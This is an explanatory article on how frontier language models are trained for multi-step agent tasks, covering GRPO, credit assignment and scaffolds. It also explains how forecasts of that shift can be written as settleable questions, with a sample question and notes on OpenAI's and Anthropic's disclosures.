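# Are frontier language models now trained to be agents, and how should early forecasts of that change be judged?

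## How language models are trained, and what agent training adds

A large language model is a program that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine these probabilities. The chatbots that became popular after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 got their conversational style from a late round of training, in which the model replies to a person's message and the training favours replies that people like. Between 2023 and early 2025, several forecasters predicted that developers would soon aim much of the training at long tasks in which the model works as an agent.

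An agent in this sense is a language model running in a loop with other software. The model issues a command to a search engine, a code interpreter or a web browser, the result comes back as text, and the model issues its next command. This is called tool use. Training a model for this work doesn't guarantee a good agent, and a good agent may find few customers. Anyone can also run a model without such training in a loop, as hobbyists did in the spring of 2023. The forecasts were about agent training, so this section starts with what training does.

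### Learning from text

Pretraining comes first and is usually the largest stage. The developer collects an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a high probability to each token that actually came next. The objective, in the mathematician's sense of the quantity that training pushes up or down, is the next-token loss:

    Loss(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(token t | tokens 1 … t−1)

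Here θ stands for the weights, which training adjusts to lower the loss, and the sum runs over all the tokens in the training text. A token adds about 0.11 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.9 of coming next, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

This formula has no term for truth or usefulness, and the output of models trained on it reflects that. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a large pretrained model from Meta. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model named George W. Bush, then continued the text as if it were a web page, moving on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and plant breeders' rights. A version with further training named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

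In mid-training, developers continue next-token prediction on a smaller, selected body of data before they turn to the later stages. Wolfe notes in *Agentic RL*, a 2026 overview of the research, that recent work has begun to add agent trajectories to pretraining and mid-training. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including what the model wrote, which commands it issued and what those commands returned. Training on these records makes a model better at predicting what an agent did next, but during that training the model takes no actions of its own, and no reward depends on whether a task succeeded.

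Agent training in the strict sense means updating a model's weights on tasks in which the model acts over several steps, receives the results of its actions, and gets a reward or correction for the outcome.

Post-training, which covers everything after mid-training, normally begins with imitating demonstrations. The developer collects prompts with good replies, written by people or stronger models, and trains the model to minimise the next-token loss on the replies. The prompt serves as context, but its tokens do not count towards the loss. Many demonstrations are whole trajectories of tool use rather than conversations. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of more than five hundred works, that a model trained on fixed examples of tool use learns to reproduce their patterns and performs poorly when a tool fails in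 a way the examples did not cover.

### Learning from rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from scores instead of demonstrations. It produces an output, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

In reinforcement learning from human preferences, the form that made ChatGPT possible, people compare pairs of replies and say which they prefer. The developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and the reward model then scores new replies by the thousand. The objective is the expected reward for one reply to one prompt:

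    J_reply(θ) = E[ r(x, y) ]

The prompt x comes from a training set, the model draws the reply y from its own probabilities, r is the score, and E means the average over many such draws. In practice, developers subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so a model trained too hard to maximise the score will start to produce high-scoring replies that read badly.

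Reinforcement learning on checkable answers uses the same formula but replaces the reward model with a program that scores each answer. For a mathematics problem, the program compares the final answer with the known one. For code, it runs tests. The score is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. This leaves no reward model to fool, though a bad test can still let a wrong answer through. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called this the "de facto new major stage" of training in 2025 (quoted in Willison, 2025). It produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Chenchen Zhang, 2026), a survey of how rewards are divided among a model's decisions, reports that a single reply to a hard competition problem can run to 30,000 tokens or more.

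Anyone grading a forecast about agents needs to distinguish reasoning training from agent training, because developers adopted both at nearly the same time and call both reinforcement learning. In reasoning training, the model writes a single reply, even if it runs to 30,000 tokens. The model may try one approach, drop it and try another, but it receives no outside information until it has finished.

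*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, writes all these methods as one formula. For each token in the training data, nudging the weights in a certain direction makes that token more likely. A training method multiplies each of these directions by a coefficient and averages the results. The methods differ in where the text comes from and how they set the coefficient. For imitation, the coefficient is always 1, so training makes every token of the demonstration more likely. For reinforcement learning, the coefficient depends on the reward and can be negative, so training also makes some tokens less likely.

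### What changes when the model acts

Zhang, Geng and colleagues describe the move from chatbots to agents as a change from one kind of decision problem to another. Preference training is a one-step problem. The prompt is the situation, the complete reply is the action, and the episode ends once the reply receives a single score.

Agent training is a many-step, partly observed problem. It adds an environment, which is a real or simulated workspace with tools, tasks and a way of checking success. If the task is to fix a bug in a software project, the environment's state includes every file in the project, every installed package and any program running in the background. The model receives much less, perhaps the forty lines of output from its last command. Its action may be ordinary text or a command, and a command can change the state, for instance by editing a file. The next state depends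 on the old state and the action, often with some randomness, because servers time out and tests sometimes fail unpredictably. Rewards may arrive along the way or only at the end.

The third objective is the expected reward over a whole trajectory:

    J_task(θ) = E[ Σ γ^t · R(s_t, a_t) ],   t = 0, 1, …, T−1

    a_t drawn from p_θ( · | h_t),   h_t = (o_0, a_0, o_1, a_1, …, o_t)

At step t, the environment is in state s_t, the model takes action a_t, and R is the reward for that step. T is the number of steps. The discount γ is at most 1, and when it is below 1, later rewards count for less. The history h_t starts with the task description o_0, then alternates between the model's actions and the resulting observations. If the only reward is a pass or fail at the end, only the last term of the sum matters. If T is 1, the formula reduces to the expected reward for one reply.

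In the survey's formulation, the model chooses based on the current observation. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) instead conditions the choice on the full history, which describes a language model better because the record of earlier steps normally stays in its context. Including the history also shows how this objective differs from predicting recorded trajectories. In an environment, a careless command at step 2 changes what the model has to work with at step 3, and the training covers those consequences, whereas step 3 of a recording stays the same whatever the model would have done at step 2.

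A single reply can also be counted as many steps, because a model writes it token by token. Wolfe and Chenchen Zhang both count each token as a step, so a long mathematical answer has thousands of them. Agent tasks therefore differ from single replies less in the number of steps than in the arrival of new information between them. When a model writes a reply, the next state is the text so far plus the token just chosen, so the model's choice fully determines it. But when a model runs a test suite, the result comes from outside the model and may be unexpected.

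Wolfe describes an experiment called ToRL (Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning) that gives limited evidence on whether the change of objective changes what models do. The researchers took a pretrained model with no post-training, connected it to a code interpreter, prompted it to mix prose with code, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Over the first hundred training steps, the share of problems that the model solved by writing code rose from 40% to 80%. The training used no demonstrations, although the prompt gave a strong hint. Most of the runs allowed only one execution of code per problem, so the trajectories were about as short as possible.

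### Eight attempts at one bug

The formulas define what to maximise but not how a pass or failure changes the weights. One widely used method for this is group-relative scoring, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, and the training compares each attempt with the rest of its group.

Take the software bug again. The model makes eight separate attempts, each in a fresh copy of the project, and the tests pass for two of them. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. The score of an attempt, its advantage, is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation:

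    pass:     (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73
    failure:  (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58

Training uses these advantages as weights on the tokens. It makes the tokens in the two passing attempts more likely, with weight 1.73, and the tokens in the six failures less likely, with weight 0.58. The weights balance, since 2 × 1.73 equals 6 × 0.58 apart from rounding. In practice, a rule called clipping also limits how far one batch of attempts can shift the probabilities.

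Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* that when rewards are pass or fail, this arithmetic makes the size of the update proportional to the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update is largest when half the attempts pass and zero when all pass or all fail, because then there is no difference to learn from. The chance that a group is wasted in this way is p^G + (1−p)^G, where p is the model's success rate on the task and G is the number of attempts. With eight attempts per group, about one group in ten is wasted for a bug that the model fixes a quarter of the time, and about two in three for a bug it fixes one time in twenty. On a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of wasted groups at 44% for groups of eight.

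This matters more for agents than for mathematics. An attempt at a mathematics problem uses some tokens, but an attempt at a software task also needs an isolated copy of the workspace and may run for a long time. If all eight attempts in a group fail, the model learns nothing from that extra time and computing. Developers training agents therefore need tasks that the current model solves only some of the time.

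A variant called Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages in the example would be +0.75 and −0.25. Lambert explains the objection to dividing by a small number, which is that it inflates the weight of tasks on which nearly all attempts have the same result. If only one attempt in eight had passed, its advantage with the division would have been +2.65. The extra weight could equally be useful, since a lone success on a hard task may be the most valuable attempt in the batch.

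### Which tokens count, and who gets the credit

Training updates a model's weights using only the tokens in a trajectory that the model produced: its reasoning, its commands and its final message. The task description does not contribute to the update, and neither do the tools' replies. Developers mask those replies out of the calculation, as Lambert explains in the 2026 lecture *Basics of LLM Tool Use and The Road to Today's Agents*. If the model had to predict the output of a test suite, it would be learning to imitate the test suite. The tools' replies still influence everything that follows them, because they are in the context from which the model chooses its next action.

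In the basic version of group-relative scoring, every token that the model produced in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model found the right file, reproduced the bug and diagnosed it correctly in one of the six failures, but then edited the wrong line, training would make the correct diagnosis less likely along with the wrong edit. Training would also make useless steps more likely if they occurred in a successful attempt, such as ten commands spent reading irrelevant documentation in one of the two passes. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

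Much of the error cancels over enough attempts, because good diagnoses appear more often in attempts that pass than in those that fail. But longer trajectories require more attempts. Chenchen Zhang puts typical agent trajectories at 10 to more than 100 turns, each consisting of a model output and a response from the environment, and cites one setup for software tasks in which attempts averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. A single wrong command at turn 3 can make such an attempt fail, and training then penalizes dozens of sensible later actions as much as the wrong command.

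It is not always possible, even in principle, to work out from the logs which step was to blame. Chenchen Zhang proves this by constructing an example. Suppose every logged attempt succeeded, and the model's choice between two commands always happened to match some hidden feature of the environment. The logs are then equally consistent with the first command being better or worse on average, so no analysis of the text can determine which is true. One way to find out is to restore the environment to exactly the state it was in before the command, run the alternative, and compare the results, but this requires saving and replaying whole workspaces.

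Researchers have proposed many partial remedies, and the survey counts 56 methods for assigning credit published between January 2024 and July 2026, 31 of which deal wholly or partly with agents. One approach scores individual steps as well as whole attempts. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines the two scores, setting the balance at each step by how improbable the model's output was. In tests on a text game about household chores and a mock shopping site, using models of 1.5 and 7 billion weights, it reports the best average success rates among the methods it compares. These models are small and the tasks are well-defined, so the result may not carry over to the largest systems. Another approach trains a separate network to estimate how well the attempt is going at each token. Wolfe reports that at least one developer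 has switched from group comparison to this approach for its longest tasks.

Agent training needs a lot of computing power because rewards are sparse, each attempt takes a lot of computation, and most of the signal is noise. A sceptic in 2023 could have made a reasonable case from these problems, but they don't rule out agent training, since a developer with enough computing power can overcome much of the noise.

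### A loop around an unchanged model

A much cheaper way to make an agent is to leave the model's weights unchanged and write ordinary software around it. This software, called a scaffold (many developers say "harness"), gives the model a goal, runs its commands and returns the results. Lambert writes the core of one in about a dozen lines. The code sends the conversation and a list of available tools to the model. If the output contains a command, the code runs it, adds the result to the conversation and repeats the process. Otherwise, it gives the output to the user and stops.

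The most famous early scaffold was AutoGPT, which the game designer Toran Bruce Richards built around OpenAI's GPT-4 in the spring of 2023. That April, Zvi Mowshowitz explained in *On AutoGPT* how it worked. A user supplied a goal, and AutoGPT prompted GPT-4 to break it into tasks, put them in order and carry them out, with plug-ins for functions such as browsing the internet. AutoGPT kept notes in a memory outside the model and fed them back in, so that GPT-4 could assess the situation, correct itself and add new tasks to the queue. Then the cycle repeated. Only the text given to GPT-4 changed between cycles. AutoGPT's successes and failures could not alter the model's weights, because OpenAI held them.

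AutoGPT became the top project on the code-sharing site GitHub within weeks, but it accomplished very little. Mowshowitz reported that it strayed from its tasks, got stuck in loops and left things half finished, and that the favourable accounts mostly concerned jobs GPT-4 could do without it.

That failure had two possible explanations. The scaffold may have been crude, in which case better code would fix it. Mowshowitz leaned toward this explanation and expected better memory, focus and plug-ins "even with zero fundamental innovations or other AI advances". Alternatively, the problem may have been the model, which had been trained to continue text and produce responses people liked in conversation, but had little practice at recovering from a mistake it had made many commands earlier. Fixing that would require training a model inside the loop. A few weeks of hobbyist experiments could not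 show which explanation was right.

In *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) sort the field into three approaches: prompting a frozen model, training on demonstrations of tool use, and training on rewards. They find that prompting is flexible and easy to set up, but slow to run and brittle on complex, multi-step tasks. They expect working products to combine all three approaches.

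Lambert's lecture includes an experiment that measured the interaction. Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA tested one model on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests attached, inside two scaffolds. The model solved 34.6% of the tasks in Qwen Code but only 3.8% in OpenAI's Codex. The researchers then trained the model through each scaffold, using the same algorithm and tasks. Its score rose only slightly in Qwen Code, to 35.2%, but reached 26.4% in Codex.

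So changing the scaffold made a difference of about 31 points without any training, and training closed most of that gap when the scaffold was unfamiliar. Someone watching a finished product work through a software project can't tell how much of its skill comes from the model's weights and how much from the surrounding code. To find that out, they need to know what the developer did in training.

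## Writing the forecast as a question that can be settled

Two people could read every internal document at OpenAI and still disagree about whether the forecast "Labs will train their models to be agents" came true. They would first have to agree on which companies count as labs and how many of them have to do it. They would also have to agree on whether a specialised coding product counts or only the general model behind the chatbot, what has to happen during training, how much of the training it has to take up, and by what date.

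In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, the forecasting website Metaculus recommends checking whether a genuine clairvoyant could look into the future and report definitively whether the event happened. It credits this test to the psychologist Philip Tetlock. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant could see everything that happens and still not know what "decline" meant. The forecast about labs fails for the same reason. Metaculus suggests replacing the question about decline with several narrower ones, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

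Even a forecast that specifies a date, a price and a place of sale can be ambiguous. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly of a cultured animal product for less than $100. According to *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, the meanings of "regularly" and "restaurant" were still unclear near the end of 2021, and an arbiter had to settle the bet.

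### Three meanings of "objective"

People often describe the forecast change as a change of objective, from optimising for conversation to optimising for finished tasks. But "objective" can mean the mathematical quantity that training pushes up or down, the tasks in the training set, or the product the company wants to sell. A developer can change any one of these without changing the others.

The mathematical objective changes when the reward depends on a whole trajectory instead of a single reply. Zhang and colleagues class both rule-based checkers and models of human preferences as single-reply rewards, so a developer that replaces its reward model with a program that marks mathematics answers has not made this change. The reward for a trajectory need not be pass or fail. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) defines it as a number between 0 and 1 for how far the model completed the task.

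The tasks can change while the formula stays the same. If a developer adds a million recorded trajectories of software work to mid-training, the model trains on a lot of agent behaviour, but the training still minimises next-token loss. The formula can also change without producing the kind of training the forecasters had in mind, as when researchers use the trajectory formula to train small models on text games.

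The product aim is the easiest of the three to find and the least informative. On its product page for Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google DeepMind advertises "agentic capabilities" for building personal assistants, but a company could pursue that aim with a scaffold and an unchanged model, as AutoGPT's creator did. By contrast, *Introducing OpenAI o3 and o4-mini* (OpenAI, 2025) says of the two reasoning models, "We also trained both models to use tools through reinforcement learning". A grader can use that sentence because it names a training method and a kind of task.

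A forecast about agent training can be graded only if it specifies both the tasks (several steps, with tools) and the form of the training (reward or correction based on the outcome). A developer's stated aim of building an agent product is only a reason to look for a statement about how it trained the model.

### A shift from what?

A forecast of a "shift" also needs a starting point, and the natural one is the main model each developer offered on the day of the forecast. If the condition already held that day, the forecaster predicted no change. Weak versions of the claim run this risk because developers had worked on tool use for some time. When Anthropic announced in October 2024 that its model Claude could operate a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard, it wrote that earlier work on tool use had laid the groundwork.

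The size of the shift matters as much as the starting point. Suppose a hypothetical developer uses 2% of its training compute for post-training, and 10% of that goes to agent tasks. Two years later, it uses 30% for post-training, and 40% of that goes to agent tasks. Agent tasks have risen from 0.2% to 12% of all training compute, a sixtyfold increase. Someone who forecast a large change of direction was right, but someone who forecast that agents would become the main thing developers train for was wrong.

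A grader also needs to know whether the forecast concerns amounts or shares. Training budgets grow, so a developer can spend more on chat training every year while its share of the total falls. "Developers will stop training models mainly as chatbots" is a claim about shares, so growth in chat training alone doesn't refute it.

### Four versions of the claim

The loose forecast covers at least four claims, each stronger than the last. In the table below, "agent tasks" means multi-step tasks that the model attempts with tools while training rewards or corrects those attempts. "Most" means more than half of the major developers on a list that the grader fixes in advance.

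| Claim | What would confirm it | What would refute it | What would leave it undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. At least one major developer trains a released model on agent tasks | One official statement to that effect about a model that customers could use | Complete accounts of training from every developer on the list, none with agent tasks | No such statement, and at least one incomplete account |
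| 2. Most major developers do so for their main model | Such statements about the main models of more than half the list | Accounts that rule it out for at least half the list | Any other combination |
| 3. For most of them, agent tasks are the largest part of post-training | Breakdowns of post-training compute with agent tasks in first place | Breakdowns from at least half the list with something else in first place | Remarks that agents were "a focus", or a count of environments without totals |
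| 4. For most of them, agent tasks take more than half of all training compute | Totals for every stage, with agent tasks above 50% | Totals from at least half the list showing that all post-training together takes 50% or less | Figures for reinforcement learning with no figure for pretraining |

Each claim in the table implies the ones above it, provided the count of agent tasks excludes recorded trajectories in pretraining and mid-training, as it must under the strict definition of agent training. So a forecaster's probabilities can't increase down the table. For example, anyone who gives a 60% probability to agent tasks being the largest part of post-training must give at least 60% to most developers using them at all.

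Confirming a version of the forecast can take much more or much less evidence than refuting it. One sentence in an announcement can confirm that some developer does agent training, but refuting that would take full disclosure from the whole industry. The claim at the other end of the table, that agent tasks take up more than half of all training, needs detailed accounts to confirm. Refuting it requires only the split between pretraining and post-training, because agent tasks can't exceed half of all training if post-training as a whole doesn't.

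The claim about the largest part of post-training needs the most careful wording of the four, because its truth can depend on what is counted. If a post-training set has 10,000 agent tasks and a million short conversations, agent tasks make up about 1% of the examples. But if the average agent attempt runs to 131,000 tokens, the figure from one software setup in the previous section, and the average conversation to 500, agent tasks make up 72% of the tokens. Compute is the better unit, because it is what the developer pays for and has to ration. It should include the processing used to generate the attempts and update the weights, but not the ordinary servers that run the workspaces.

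The criteria should also list the training categories before anyone sees the figures, because how they are divided can change which one ranks first. Suppose agent tasks take 30% of post-training compute, conversation takes 25% and single-reply reasoning takes 45%. Agent tasks rank second. If reasoning is split into mathematics, code and science at 15% each, agent tasks rank first, even though the training is the same.

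### Silence, side products and mathematics

Developers often describe their training in terms that fit several methods. The *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, from Google DeepMind, states that the model's reinforcement learning "can leverage multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving data". Multi-step reasoning can take place inside a single reply, and theorem proving could mean either that the model used a proof checker many times while working or that a program checked the finished proof once. Google's public summary of Gemini's training data (2026) lists "reinforcement learning data" in the post-training set, a term that covers both agentic and non-agentic training. The *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, also from Google DeepMind, lists agentic tool use among the abilities tested, but testing an ability doesn't show how the model was trained. On these statements alone, a forecast that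 models would be trained as agents should be judged "undecided".

A developer's silence about agent training is some evidence that it did none, because a company that sells agents would surely want to advertise having trained them. The strength of that evidence depends on how often developers that did the training disclose it. A forecaster might start from even odds that a developer did agent training, and assume that a developer that did none would never claim it. If developers that did the training disclose it 70% of the time, silence lowers the probability from 50% to 23%. If they disclose it 20% of the time, silence lowers it only to 44%. Nobody knows the true rate, and it probably differs from company to company. A forecaster can therefore use silence to adjust a probability, but a grader should not treat it as a refutation, because it may only reflect the company's publicity policy.

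Criteria should also accept any official document, because descriptions of the same model vary. OpenAI announced that it had trained o3 and o4-mini to use tools through reinforcement learning. In the system card published the same day, the safety document that accompanies a release, OpenAI (2025) described the training as "large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought". Someone who read only that sentence would classify both models as trained for reasoning rather than tool use.

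Evidence about how a developer trains a specialised model may not apply to its main model. OpenAI sold a specialised coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, before it released GPT-5.4. *Introducing GPT-5.4*, OpenAI's announcement, describes the newer model as its "first mainline reasoning model" to incorporate the coding model's abilities. Agent training of the Codex model could confirm that at least one developer trains a released model this way, but it would not show that OpenAI trained its main model this way. The word "incorporates" also doesn't specify how GPT-5.4 gained those abilities. OpenAI could have trained it on the same tasks or had it imitate the coding model's trajectories, and only training on the tasks is agent training in the strict sense.

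The term "main model" needs a definition. In April 2025 OpenAI called o3 its most powerful reasoning model and offered it to paying subscribers, while free users could try only the smaller o4-mini, by selecting an option before they sent a message. So o3 is the main model if the term means the most capable model on general sale, but not if it means the one most people use without choosing. The first definition suits forecasts about what developers train for, because a developer's most capable model shows where it is putting its effort. The second suits forecasts about the public's experience of AI.

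Training on mathematics can count as agent training if the model can run a program in a code interpreter, read the result and then run another. Training it to give a single reply does not count, however long the reply. Most of the runs in the ToRL experiment do not qualify, because they allowed only one execution of code per problem. The rule requires a second command after the first result because that is the least "several steps" can mean.

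A forecast question can be too precise. *Systematizing Epistemics* gives the example of a question on whether Senate Democrats will pass a particular numbered bill with 51 votes. The question is clear, but it would resolve wrongly if the same provisions passed inside another bill. A forecast about agents would have the same fault if its criteria required the words "reinforcement learning". A developer might let its model attempt thousands of tasks, keep the successful attempts and train the model to imitate them. The criteria should include this as agent training, because the outcome of each attempt decides whether the model learns from it.

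### Which date counts

FutureSearch, in *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, asks what it would mean for the robotaxi company Waymo to "expand to London". It could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these may come months apart. Agent training also has several possible dates, because the developer trains the model, later releases it, and discloses how it was trained at the release or afterwards.

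Claude's computer use shows how much the choice can affect the result. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from November 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined a leading model being fine-tuned as an agent in the third quarter of 2024. Another participant had already warned that such scenarios would be tricky to adjudicate. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) dates the release of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 22 October, as does the AI Agent Index, a public database of agent systems. Judged by release date, the model missed the forecast by 22 days, since the quarter ended on 30 September.

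Judged by when the model was trained, the forecast very probably came true on time. In *Developing a computer use model*, Anthropic explains that it trained Claude on a few pieces of simple software, such as a calculator and a text editor, without internet access, after "a great deal of trial and error". It then tested the model's safety and prepared a public product. Anthropic gives no dates for the training, but it is very unlikely that all of this took only 22 days.

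Although the forecast was about training, the training date is a poor basis for judging it, because outsiders seldom know the date and often there isn't a single one. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress published in 2025, described a fictional company that "finishes training" a model late that year, but added that the phrase was by then a bit of a misnomer, since developers would keep updating their models with more data or partly retraining them. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a review by the same writers, judged that this had held up. It said that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 probably all continued from the same base model, but noted that this was an outsiders' guess.

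The disclosure date, by contrast, is easy to find, but it can be a poor guide to when the training happened, because a company may explain its methods a year later.

The release date is the best compromise. Anyone can look it up, and it can make a correct forecast look late but not a late one look correct, because a model released before the deadline must have been trained before it. Disclosure of the training then serves as evidence and may arrive within a fixed period after the deadline, such as a year. If a forecast was about training and the release missed the deadline by a few months, the grader should report both verdicts, "late by release, probably on time by training", and say which one enters the score. A difference of a few months hardly matters for a forecast with a ten-year horizon, but it can decide the result when the horizon is ten months.

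The rule excludes models that a developer trains and keeps for its own staff, and those may be the developer's strongest agents.

### Two examples of good practice

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above the level of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The clairvoyant would struggle to say whether that had happened. In late 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewrote the forecast in terms of work that AI systems could take over. On his reading, powerful AI could fully or almost fully automate AI research and development, as well as the remote part of scientific research at most companies in most relevant fields. It could also automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, though perhaps not all at once, because there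 might not be enough computing power.

Greenblatt also set a deadline of the start of July 2027, and would call the prediction clearly false if AI systems obviously couldn't do any of these things by then. "Early 2027" most naturally means the first third of the year, though a charitable reader might stretch it to the first half. Anthropic had given no probability, and its wording ranged from "we expect" to "could". Greenblatt assumed it meant 50%, noted that a well-calibrated forecaster's 50% predictions often fail, and put his own estimate at around 6%.

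Since July 2027 was a long time to wait, Greenblatt worked backwards to earlier milestones by compressing the timeline of *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length. On the compressed timeline, AI systems would usually succeed by June 2026 at engineering tasks that take an AI company's staff two weeks. He wrote down what he would conclude if that happened, which included raising his estimate from 6% to about 15%. Critics rarely commit themselves like this. But Anthropic never endorsed the milestones, so a miss would count against Greenblatt's reconstruction before it counted against the company's forecast. The outcome could also be unclear if systems could automate only one of the three kinds of work.

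He expects employees of AI companies to be able to judge fairly easily whether AI has automated their own research, while outsiders may have to wait. The same applies to judging what share of compute goes to agent tasks. He also distrusts the share of code that AI writes as a measure, because it is easy to measure but has no clear relation to useful output. Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them only 20–40% faster at a time when, he thought, it was probably writing most of the code they committed. A count of agent training environments could mislead in the same way, because a thousand trivial ones may matter less than ten hard ones.

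The other example, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which argued it was strikingly plausible that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. The scorecard rates eight of the essay's predictions: three are "on track", one is "wrong", two are "open" and two are "pending". Its compiler states in advance what would reverse each of the main verdicts. The prediction rated "wrong" was that open-source AI would fall behind because the leading companies would keep their methods secret. The compiler will move it back to "open" if the gap between open and proprietary models widens past about 18 months for two generations in a row, or if open models turn out to owe much of their performance to copying proprietary ones and developers durably block the copying.

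Ambiguous claims get the meaning a careful reader would have given them in 2024, rather than "the most defensible retreat available in hindsight". This is a good rule, and stricter than the usual practice. *AI 2027* predicted coding agents that take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Its writers saw no especially large use of that kind, but judged the "spirit" of the prediction correct because people were using agents with growing autonomy. They may well be right, but forecasters who grade their own predictions by their spirit will rarely find them wrong.

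Some forecasts are hard to settle because one sentence contains two predictions. A reader objected to the scorecard's verdict of "wrong" because leading companies still had a clear advantage, and the compiler conceded that "open source will fade" and "secret methods give a durable lead" are different propositions. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) had the same problem with a forecast that AI would not yet be able to write a publishable mathematics paper from scratch. AI agents had by then settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could write up the work, and the forecast had covered both the mathematics and the writing.

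The scorecard's "on track" rating describes progress, and no scoring rule can use it until it becomes a yes or a no. The prediction about AI researchers will fail on 1 January 2028 unless some system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by then. The compiler has not yet defined "meaningful", but he promises to do so before the deadline and has asked readers for suggestions.

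### A sample question

The following question tests the claim that most major developers do agent training for their main model. It is worded as if written at the start of 2024.

> **Will at least three of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI train a main model on multi-step tool use and release it between 1 January 2024 and 31 December 2025?**
>
> 1. A developer's main model is the one it describes as the most capable general-purpose model it offers to paying customers at the time. Models sold only for coding, research or browser control do not count.
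> 2. Training on multi-step tool use means giving the model tasks in which it sends a command to outside software, reads the reply and can send at least one more command. The training must reward, select or correct the model's own attempts according to their results.
> 3. Training on single replies, training to predict recorded trajectories, and changes to a scaffold do not count.
> 4. The release date is the day (UTC) on which ordinary customers can first use the model. Previews for selected testers do not count.
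> 5. Evidence may come from any official document or on-the-record statement by the developer that appears by 31 December 2026. Test scores and descriptions of what the model can do are not enough.
> 6. A developer is "confirmed" if the evidence shows that it released a main model trained this way in the period. It is "ruled out" if it released no main model in the period, if it denies such training for every main model it released then, or if its complete accounts of their training include none. Otherwise it is "undecided".
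> 7. The question resolves Yes as soon as three developers are confirmed, and No as soon as two are ruled out. If neither has happened by 31 December 2026, the question is void and the grader publishes the count.
> 8. If another company buys one of the four developers, the acquired developer's line of models keeps its place on the list. An arbiter whom the forecasters name in advance, and who has made no forecast on the question, settles disputes.

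The numbers in the seventh clause follow from the list having four items. Once two are ruled out, three can no longer be confirmed, so there is no reason to wait.

OpenAI's o3 shows how the clauses work. It went on sale to subscribers on 16 April 2025 as the company's most powerful reasoning model, and OpenAI stated that it had trained the model to use tools through reinforcement learning. The announcement describes o3 searching the web, looking at the results and trying new searches. Most graders would accept the small inference that the training tasks also allowed more than one command. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is harder to judge because Anthropic described training on multi-step computer work but did not specify whether Claude learned from the results of its own attempts or from demonstrations. That announcement alone therefore does not settle whether Anthropic meets the second clause.

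One objection is that the question is biased towards Yes. Companies usually announce what they have done and rarely what they haven't, so most of the cases that ought to resolve No will end up void. One remedy is to ask a companion question about whether at least three of the four will *publicly state*, by the same final date, that they trained such a model. Silence then counts as a No, so the question always resolves. But this is a forecast about disclosure, and its title has to make that clear. Metaculus's approval checklist includes the same requirement, that the headline match the criteria exactly. If a forecaster gives 90% to the training and 60% to the public statement, the two numbers together also show how much secrecy the forecaster expects.

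## Checking what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI say about their training

To answer the sample question, a grader needs a dated record of what OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have disclosed about their training. Because none of the four publishes the code and data behind its main models, the record consists of launch announcements, the system cards and model cards released with models, and an occasional technical report. The companies write these for customers, safety reviewers and regulators, so they may omit the detail a grader needs or mention it in a passage about something else.

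### What OpenAI had already done by mid-2023

Some of this change had already happened when forecasters predicted it, and they deserve no credit for that part. In 2021 a team at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, to answer questions from an internet forum using a text-only web browser (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). At each step the model received a written summary of the question, the current page and its progress so far. It then issued one command, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. After at most 100 actions it wrote an answer with references.

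The team recorded people answering about 6,000 questions with the same browser and trained the models to imitate their commands. It also collected about 21,500 human comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a reward model. The team tried using the reward model in two ways. In reinforcement learning, the model browsed and answered, the reward model scored the final answer, and training adjusted the model's weights based on the score. In rejection sampling, the model made up to 64 attempts at a question and the system kept the answer with the highest score. Rejection sampling uses more computing power per question but does not change the weights.

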